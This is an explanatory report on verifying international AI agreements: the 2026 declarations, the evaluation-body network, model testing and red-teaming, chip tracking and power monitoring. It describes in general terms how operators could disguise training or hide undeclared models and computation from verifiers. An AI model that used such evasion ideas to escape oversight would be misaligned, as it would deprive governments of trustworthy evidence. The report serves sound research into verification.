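# Verifying international AI agreements through networks of national evaluation bodies

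## What has been agreed, and what national AI evaluation bodies do

Verification, in international agreements, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its commitments. Under nuclear treaties, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit declared sites and compare their measurements with the state's reports. Advanced AI has no such inspectorate, but some governments have public offices that test AI models for them, and offices from ten jurisdictions compare methods through an international network. In September 2026, political leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN member states to explore an institution that could, among other things, "enable verification" for the most capable models. The testing offices are a natural place to look for the evidence such an institution would need, because their staff already know how to test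 models, but verification differs from their current work and nobody has assigned it to them.

An evaluation body here means a public office that tests advanced AI models for a government, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Singapore AI Safety Institute or France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). These bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). A member is a jurisdiction whose evaluation body belongs to the Network ("jurisdiction" because the European Union holds one of the ten places). A party is a state that has accepted the commitments in an agreement. A state can be one without being the other. Norway helped launch one of the 2026 declarations and signed another without belonging to the Network, while South Korea belongs to the Network but was on neither declaration's list at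 launch.

### What happens when an evaluation body tests a model

A model is the trained core of a system such as a chatbot. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which a computer uses to turn an input (usually text) into an output. People cannot yet reliably work out a model's abilities from these numbers, so evaluators use structured tests, called evaluations, in which they set the model tasks and mark the results. An evaluation can measure what a model is able to do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using the model for harmful tasks and to stop the model from carrying them out.

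Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a company's computers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which summarises the Network's guidance, divides this work into four parts. The testers begin by turning the concern into a question that tasks can answer, and they choose a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. They then decide which settings the model runs under and what counts as a success. Two teams can get different scores from the same model if one lets it work for longer or marks more leniently.

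Elicitation, which takes the most skill, means trying to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and settings. A model may fail a task in a plain chat window but complete it when testers let it run code and try several times. Testers therefore repeat this process. They then run the full set of tasks and keep logs, partly to catch their own mistakes, such as a broken tool that makes the model look weaker than it is.

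To test safeguards, evaluators act as attackers and try to get the model to do things its developer has tried to block. This is called red-teaming.

Either way, the result describes one model, under one set of conditions, at one time, and is not yet a finding about a state. UK AISI reports that INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to be clear at the outset about which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. An evaluation body normally works for its own government. In verification, it would also serve other governments, which have different needs and some of which may have little reason to trust it.

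### The Network and its mandate

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which governments released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. On 21 November 2024, evaluation bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco and launched the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

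The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wanted "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" (*Mission Statement*, 2024). They planned to work in four areas: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, testing, shared guidance on matters such as how to interpret a test, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. In testing, they hoped to build common best practices and possibly run joint exercises.

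This falls well short of what a verifier would need. The members do not promise one another access to any model. The testing work "may include" sharing the results of domestic evaluations, but does not have to, and all four areas are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members also act "in line with our mandates", so the Network gives no national office powers beyond those its own government has granted. There is no procedure for deciding that a member has broken a commitment, and the text contains almost no firm commitments, since its main verbs are "plan", "intend" and "aim". The words "verification", "compliance" and "inspection" do not appear, and this was probably deliberate. The founders describe their institutes as technical organisations, and scientists exchange results more freely when they do not expect those results to be used to accuse their own country.

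In early December 2025 the members met again in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and adopted the present name. According to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became Network Coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same. "Safety" dropped out of the title and "measurement" came in. It would be easy to read too much into a name, but if the change moved the Network at all with respect to verification, it moved it further towards the science of measurement and away from judging anybody's conduct. (Better measurement is, of course, something a verifier would want too.)

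The most recent large meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine-learning conference. Around the same time, the Network completed its first best-practice document, which is the basis for the four-part description of testing above. The document is written for third-party evaluators, and nothing in UK AISI's account of the meeting suggests that members discussed checking one another's governments. Members will next work on agentic capabilities, meaning what models can do when they carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision.

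### The declarations of 2026

The push for verification has come from heads of government. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short statement, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The statement carried 22 names, including two from Finland and the president of the European Commission, so it covered twenty countries, among them Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have endorsed the statement by then, since it stayed open, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland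 twice.

The leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

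This request to UN member states is the clearest high-level endorsement of AI verification in any of the 2026 texts, but it is limited. The leaders only ask member states to explore an institution, and they do not specify whose conduct it would verify. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the statement is not binding, creates no UN agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no global testing regime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the launch signatories.

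Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Unlike the September statement, it was signed by companies as well as governments. In the version that Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers commit to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models and to building mechanisms for shutting them down.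 Governments and companies also promise to work on sharing information about serious incidents.

Much of this would be useful to a verifier, especially the standard format and the repository. But developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". On a plain reading, a company that gives outsiders little access today could continue to do so. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those same authorities. This is domestic regulation, and no signatory agrees to let another check whether it regulates properly.

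Published versions of the Paris text differ on whether they include the word "verification". The version on the French presidency's site, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has the same sentence without "verification". It is unclear whether a negotiator objected to the word or an office posted an earlier draft. The practical difference is small, since none of the commitments that follow uses the word.

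The lists of signatories do not match either. The Canadian list has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one company, Sakana AI. The three extra states may have endorsed the declaration later, since the Prime Minister of Canada's page describes it as open and the list as still changing. Alternatively, whoever compiled the Dutch list may have copied the states from an attendance list. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), citing an Élysée communiqué, names the governments whose leaders attended, and those governments plus France are exactly the nine on the Dutch list. The signatures of the six states on both lists are secure, but those of Japan, Sierra Leone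 and the United Kingdom need confirmation.

Critics focused on enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk, and reported the view of the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Dutch government classifies the text as a "diplomatic statement", which seems right because it has political weight, but a signatory that ignored it would face embarrassment at most. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

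### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have instead dealt with each other directly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. In separate accounts, the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, and the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

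If AI agents from one country broke into infrastructure in the other, officials could use an incident channel to quickly reassure the other government that no deliberate attack was under way. That government would still have to take their word for it. Much also depends on details that neither government had published by mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder whom AFP consulted for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wanted to know whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the channel.

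The dialogue is closer to the work of evaluation bodies. Before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models ahead of release. Sharing practices is a much smaller step than sharing results, and smaller still than sharing models, but two governments that wanted to check each other's claims would probably have to start there.

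Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. In the same week Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen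 even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that another meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Inside the United States, the main new instrument is the White House accord, a pledge by companies to the administration. It is not an international agreement and puts no obligation on any state. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December 2026, and the White House then announced milestones (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire its own external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for controls that keep models from reaching digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and each aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. None of the milestones includes a role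 for a government evaluation body.

### From a commitment to a finding

As of December 2026, none of these international texts legally requires any state to limit or test its models. A hypothetical example can show what evaluation bodies would have to do if one did. In this example, several states promise not to allow the release of any model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

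Verification starts with the wording of the commitment. "Could guide" has to become a claim that some specified observation would count for or against, or no test can settle whether a party has complied. The parties then need a tester with the skill to do the work and enough independence that rival governments will believe it. The tester needs access to the model, preferably before release, and some assurance that it is the same model the public will get. The test has to be searching enough that failing to find the dangerous ability is meaningful evidence that the model lacks it. The other parties then need a report with enough detail to judge the result, but without trade secrets or instructions for making the weapon. The last step is a formal finding that the party has complied, that it has breached the commitment, or that the evidence does not allow a judgement either way.

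Evaluation bodies already run tests and write reports for their own governments, on terms those governments set. A failure at any other step of verification can make this work useless as evidence about a state. For example, a body may run an excellent test on the wrong model, or write a sound report that nobody has the authority to draw a finding from.

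## Which commitments a model test can check

An evaluator cannot check a promise to "develop AI responsibly" until the parties restate it as a testable claim, one that a specified observation would count for or against.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These labels roughly match distinctions made elsewhere in the field. Oversight relies on people with access, such as inspectors, auditors and evaluators. Proof relies on records or mathematics that let an outsider confirm a fact about a computation without seeing the secrets in it. Infrastructure means controls and instruments attached to chips and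 data centres. On this reading, a model test by an evaluation body is a form of oversight, and many of the claims that states care about need another kind of verification.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) gives examples of checkable claims: that a set of computers is only doing inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and no training (adjusting a model's parameters to make it more capable), that the model running on those computers has passed certain evaluations, and that training follows agreed code and data. Only the claim about evaluations involves a model test, and checking it also requires showing that the model in use is the one that passed. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in demand for such checks.

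### A clause to work with

Clauses about hacking are easier to write than clauses about biological weapons, because testers can build a fake company network and count how often a model breaks through it. A hypothetical agreement might say:

> No party allows general release of a model that completes a specified 32-step simulated network attack in more than 10% of attempts, unless its safeguards block that use.

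A tester can check the 10% limit by counting successful attempts. In each attempt, the model starts outside the simulated network and succeeds only if it completes all 32 steps needed to reach a target, such as a protected database. A model that succeeds in 30 out of 100 attempts is over the limit, though rates close to 10% are harder to judge for statistical reasons. The word "specified" matters as much as the number because the success rate depends on the exact network, the tools the model may use and how long it may keep trying.

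The exception for safeguards requires another test, because a model could be far over the limit and still be lawful to release if its safeguards stop the public from using it for attacks. Evaluators would therefore need to test the model with safeguards off, to measure its ability, and with safeguards on, as customers would get it. Once the model is on sale, a foreign evaluation body can attack the safeguards through an ordinary customer account, but it usually cannot measure the underlying ability without the developer's help. Open-weight models are easier to test, since their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run the full test. The agreement would also need to define how strong the safeguards must be, because attackers with more time and skill will get past safeguards that stop a casual user.

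The rest of the clause is about conduct. Whether a release is "general" depends on who can use the model, and a developer that offers it to forty selected companies has arguably not released it generally. Whether a party "allows" a release depends on its laws and on what its officials did. No evaluation of the model can answer either question, but the parties could settle both fairly easily with good definitions and public information.

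A party could also comply with the clause while the danger remained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates compliance with a technical rule from whether the rule serves its purpose. Evaluators might establish beyond doubt that a model completes the simulated attack in 4% of attempts, but the model might still be good at attacking networks built differently from the simulated one. Finding out whether the clause makes anyone safer would take separate research.

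### Seven kinds of commitment

Some of the commitments that states might make suit model tests much better than others.

| Commitment | What a model test would show | What it would miss | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit on release | Whether the tested model exceeds the limit under agreed settings | Whether the public gets the same model; later updates | Proof of the model's identity; checks after release |
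| Working safeguards | Whether skilled attackers get past them during the test | Later changes; attacks that nobody tried | Repeat tests on the live service; records of changes |
| Testing before release | What a proper test would have found | Whether the developer ran one, and when | Dated test records; the original testers' account |
| Incident reporting | At most, whether the model can behave as a report describes | Incidents that nobody reported | System logs; staff; victims |
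| Security of model weights | Almost nothing | Theft, copying and weak access controls | Security audits and inspections |
| Cap on training compute | The ability of the finished model | How much computation its training took | Chip records; re-running of declared work; data-centre monitoring |
| Pause in training | Nothing about current training | Any run whose model remains unreleased | Monitoring of all large data centres; whistleblowers |

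Capability limits and safeguards are closest to what evaluation bodies already test. The main gap is confirming that the model tested in the laboratory is the same as the one on the market, which attestation (a signed technical record of which model ran on which hardware) might eventually make possible. Developers can also change safeguards overnight. A successful attack during a test is good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate that day, but a failed attack provides little evidence about the version customers use six months later.

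A model test cannot show whether a developer met a duty to test before release, because that duty concerns a procedure. Another country's evaluators could test the model after launch and get excellent results without learning whether anybody had tested it beforehand. The wording can also make the duty weaker than it looks. One proposed US framework would require an evaluation before release by the US evaluation body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, CAISI could not block a release under this framework, and developers could go ahead if it had not finished by a deadline. A state could then truthfully report that it requires testing even if models were released before their evaluations were finished.

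The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (2026) that developers offering generative AI services to the public in China must complete some security assessments and filings before launch, and that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. China's current rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories during training. So a US-Chinese commitment to "test before release" could mean quite different things in the two countries unless the text specified the tests, who runs them and when a test counts as complete.

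Incident reporting is even harder to check. An evaluator could try to reproduce the behaviour described in a report, which might help show that the report is accurate, but a missing report would be the more serious failure. The planned incident channel between the United States and China can only carry what each government knows. No US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents, and the White House accord sets neither a duty to notify regulators nor a deadline, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026) notes. Washington could therefore unintentionally fail to report an incident because the company involved never disclosed it. Defining an incident will also take time. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that, four years after the US Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, there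 is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

Tests of a model are close to useless for checking the security of its weights (its parameters), because a stolen copy gives the same answers as the original. Security depends on who can copy the file and how quickly the developer would notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine whole organisations, including their information security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. This is ordinary audit work and could produce good evidence, but auditors would need access to a company's security arrangements, and knowledge of those arrangements could also help a foreign government steal the model.

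A model test cannot verify a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. More computation tends to produce a more able model, but so do better algorithms and data, and an evaluator who finds a very able model cannot tell which of them made the difference. Drafters usually count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, sets its training limits in FLOP and relies on tracking AI chips to verify them.

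A pause is the hardest commitment to verify by testing models, because a developer could secretly keep training and never release the result, leaving evaluators with no model to test. Interest in this kind of commitment has grown. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. One way to verify a pause would be to let computers keep running inference and check that they do nothing else. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, expresses confidence in this approach only with measures such as accounting for more than 95% of all computation, or wiping memory every few minutes. Its author knows of no prototype that reaches that level.

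### Declared and undeclared activity

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on activity a party has declared, meaning reported about itself, and checks on activity it has not. For declared activity, a verifier must establish that models and their outputs were produced as the party claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared activity, the verifier must account for all use of known data centres and establish that nobody is operating hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

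Evaluation bodies are experts in checking the properties of declared models, and better tests would not enable them to check commitments about anything else. Suppose a developer declares three models, and evaluators find that each completes the simulated attack in under 10% of attempts. The developer also has a fourth, undeclared model in the same building that completes it every time. The test results would be the same whether or not the fourth model existed, because a model's answers depend only on its own parameters, the input and the settings. For the same reason, testing the declared models could not reveal a training run in the next room.

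For a related reason, a model test cannot check commitments about internal use. It can establish that a model is able to write attack code or help design its successor, but not whether the developer's staff are using it that way. Evidence of that use would have to come from logs, staff or instruments on the computers. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took. Such records would help with declared systems, but a developer could still have an undeclared one.

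Site visits alone do not solve the problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Requiring developers to document their systems' capabilities does not remove the need for outside verification either, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

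How much an undeclared model matters depends on the commitment. The 32-step clause restricts general release, so a developer that keeps an undeclared model in its laboratory does not breach the clause until it releases the model, and other governments can then find out about it. A clause about release is therefore much easier to verify than a pause. But it also prohibits less, and it would not reassure states worried about what companies do in private with their most capable models.

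### Finding the chips

Most research on undeclared activity concentrates on hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, identifies ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, and groups them into three classes. National technical means, which a state can use without the other side's consent, are remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Hardware-dependent methods are location tracking for chips, and chips that automatically report unauthorised use. None of the ten is a model test. The survey treats all ten as imperfect and recommends combining them so that one method covers the weaknesses of another.

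Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could in principle follow each new chip from the factory. Data centres are harder to find, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. For existing chips, inspectors could visit declared sites, count the hardware and install cameras to check that it stays there. These inspections could start at once if governments let the inspectors in. New chips might instead confirm their location remotely by exchanging signals with servers at known places, since a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second cannot be on another continent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes using the same technique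 to enforce export controls, which would give states practice with it before an international agreement depended on it.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that if dangerous models came to need fewer chips, the first part of such a system to fail would be the search for existing hidden facilities, which would become intractable. They expect monitoring of known facilities and tracking of new chips to keep working fairly well. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. At the same power per chip, each group would draw about 5 megawatts, so satellites could miss all of them.

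Public information leaves large gaps too. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. A determined effort could find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and governments have other sources. Still, the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, remain unknown, and an agreement that depended on a complete count would first have to account for those chips.

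### Checking what known chips are doing

Once a verifier knows where the chips are, it can try to account for how they are used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do and the verifier checks the register, partly by re-running samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The verifier then assesses whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited training run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so if the verifier can confirm how 95% of them were used, 360,000 are unexplained. Unexplained chip-hours become a greater concern as algorithms improve, because the same number then produces a more capable model.

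Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each intended to be largely independent of the others. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, namely network taps that record the data passing between chips and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The system is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover small-scale work. For network records, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to log everything that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, as raw evidence of what the cluster did. The search for undeclared computers is deliberately outside its scope.

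Power monitoring has the most recent experimental results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables feeding a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training is distinguishable from inference because only training updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power draw briefly drops in a recognisable pattern.

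They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. A classifier trained on the other disguises, but not the one being tested, caught at least 99% of the recordings of disguised training for three of them. For the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be a serious drawback even if one partly succeeded. These are good results for an early experiment, but they come from one chip, and the probe requires physical access and probably a continuing presence on site. With thousands of chips and a new reading every few seconds, an error rate of 3% would also produce many false alarms, unless the verifier could combine readings so that the errors cancelled out.

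A meter on a whole data centre would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this case. Chips that train one model together work in step, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm (0.9 times a second in one example). Ordinary inference has no such rhythm, so the method depends on the training chips staying in step.

Recognising training is a different task from measuring how much computation took place, which is what a compute cap requires. Wasil and colleagues thought it should be possible to turn a data centre's energy use into a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, though perhaps only for detecting large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give grounds for doubt when the operator is trying to cheat. In their model,

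power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The meter measures only the total on the left, and the operator controls everything on the right, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same reading. In the worst case, measurements on Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of operation run faster than the declared kind. Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. A power meter could therefore be a useful part of compute accounting, but would be a poor substitute for it. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which somebody would have to verify separately.

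Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that avoids some of this inference from measurements. Chips could be installed in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that groups must exchange to train one big model together. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, although it would suit an agreement to stop large training runs much better than one that permits them up to a cap.

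### How much of this is ready

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal. In their view, states could not yet verify rules on the calculations inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner. This would require purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres, plus a jointly checked data centre where the parties could run confidential computations. The researchers expected verification to remain limited for AI-enabled weapons even after five years. Their estimates rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve quickly.

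The other surveys broadly agree. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the mechanisms they describe need years of development, but that governments willing to admit inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small and the same people appear repeatedly. Scher and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the six-layer study, both also worked on the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues.

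Scher and Thiergart differ more from Baker and colleagues on methods that rely on people, which are the easiest to introduce. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, since a large secret project needs many staff and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. These methods seem likely to work for a commercial laboratory whose engineers change jobs often, but their effectiveness seems less clear for a state that can threaten its citizens.

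Small-scale prototypes exist. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running declared work on one rack of H200 chips. According to the same article, the start-up Lucid Computing operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes its findings, including failures. Verification would be much harder in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and an operator who does not want the equipment there.

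Evaluation bodies could contribute to this work without becoming inspectors. Baker and colleagues list national AI safety institutes among the possible funders of verification research and partners in pilot programmes, and the Institute for Progress recommends that countries with such institutes jointly build technical capacity for verification. Counting chips or attaching meters to another state's data centres would require powers of entry that the Network's founding text does not give its members.

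## Who may join the network and who is qualified to test

None of the Network's main public texts contains rules of admission. In its mission statement of November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes named its ten founders and promised to "actively engage" countries in all regions by sharing information and tools, but the statement contains no membership criteria, no application procedure and nothing about who decides. Just before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the Network had no formal procedure for judging eligibility or making decisions. They thought it was better described as "a gathering of various different entities" than as an entity itself.

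The network's founding members joined through diplomacy. Nine of the ten had signed the Seoul Statement in May 2024. Germany and Italy had also signed it and seemed likely to join, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS. But in September the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. Germany and Italy take part only through the European Union's seat.

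The Network had no eligibility procedure, so founding members did not have to prove that they could test a model, and some did not yet have an institute. France had not named one when CSIS wrote, shortly before the launch. Australia announced its institute in December 2025, a year after it helped found the Network.

A fact sheet published by NIST, the US standards agency, called the ten "initial members", which suggested that others would follow, but UK AISI listed the same ten in July 2026. Germany is the obvious candidate. Its government decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Three months later it had still not settled the institute's mandate or what would happen when the institute's researchers found a serious risk (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From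 Other Countries*). The plan includes cooperation with similar bodies abroad, but The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* does not mention an application to the Network.

Germany may get much of what it wants without one. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, named Germany among the countries the UK would work with and said many others wanted to learn from UK AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

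The lack of rules does little harm while the Network only compares methods, but it would be a serious problem in a treaty. If an agreement let "any member of the Network" test models on behalf of the parties, the ten current members could add or exclude testers as they liked, and a party outside the Network would have no say.

### The proposals for tiers

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three levels of membership. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the members shared, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was just beginning, would join working groups and see selected material but have no vote. Observers could include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies, and would contribute to particular projects. A secretariat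 would have permanent places for the most developed institutes (probably the British and American ones) and rotating places for other core members.

CSIS concentrated on the Network's purpose, urging members to choose goals, deliverables and timelines that would justify the staff time and money. It also listed leadership structures among the mechanisms they should consider. The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted clear criteria and terms for membership, and a secretariat to manage admissions. It also suggested in *Safer together*, its summary of that work, that groups of countries could share a regional institute, as EU members do.

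The Network has announced no tiers, votes or admission criteria since then. The closest it has come is the role of Network Coordinator, which the UK took on in December 2025. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the role as helping to shape the science and mentions no authority over membership.

The tiers would have been useful for managing the network's membership, but they would not have shown a verifier which countries can test models well, because they are based on whether a country has an institute and how developed it is. A country could found a well-staffed institute, become a core member and still be poor at bringing out a model's dangerous abilities.

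### What the members have to work with

UK AISI has far more funding than CAISI, the other of the two best-known bodies, although published figures differ. CAISI, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the same figure and puts it at about an eighth of the British budget. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, give $15 million for the American body and nearly $90 million for the British one. That fits Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than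 three times its staff. The British budget is therefore around $80 million to $90 million, and the sources differ mostly on the American one.

The US Congress may raise CAISI's budget. A bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

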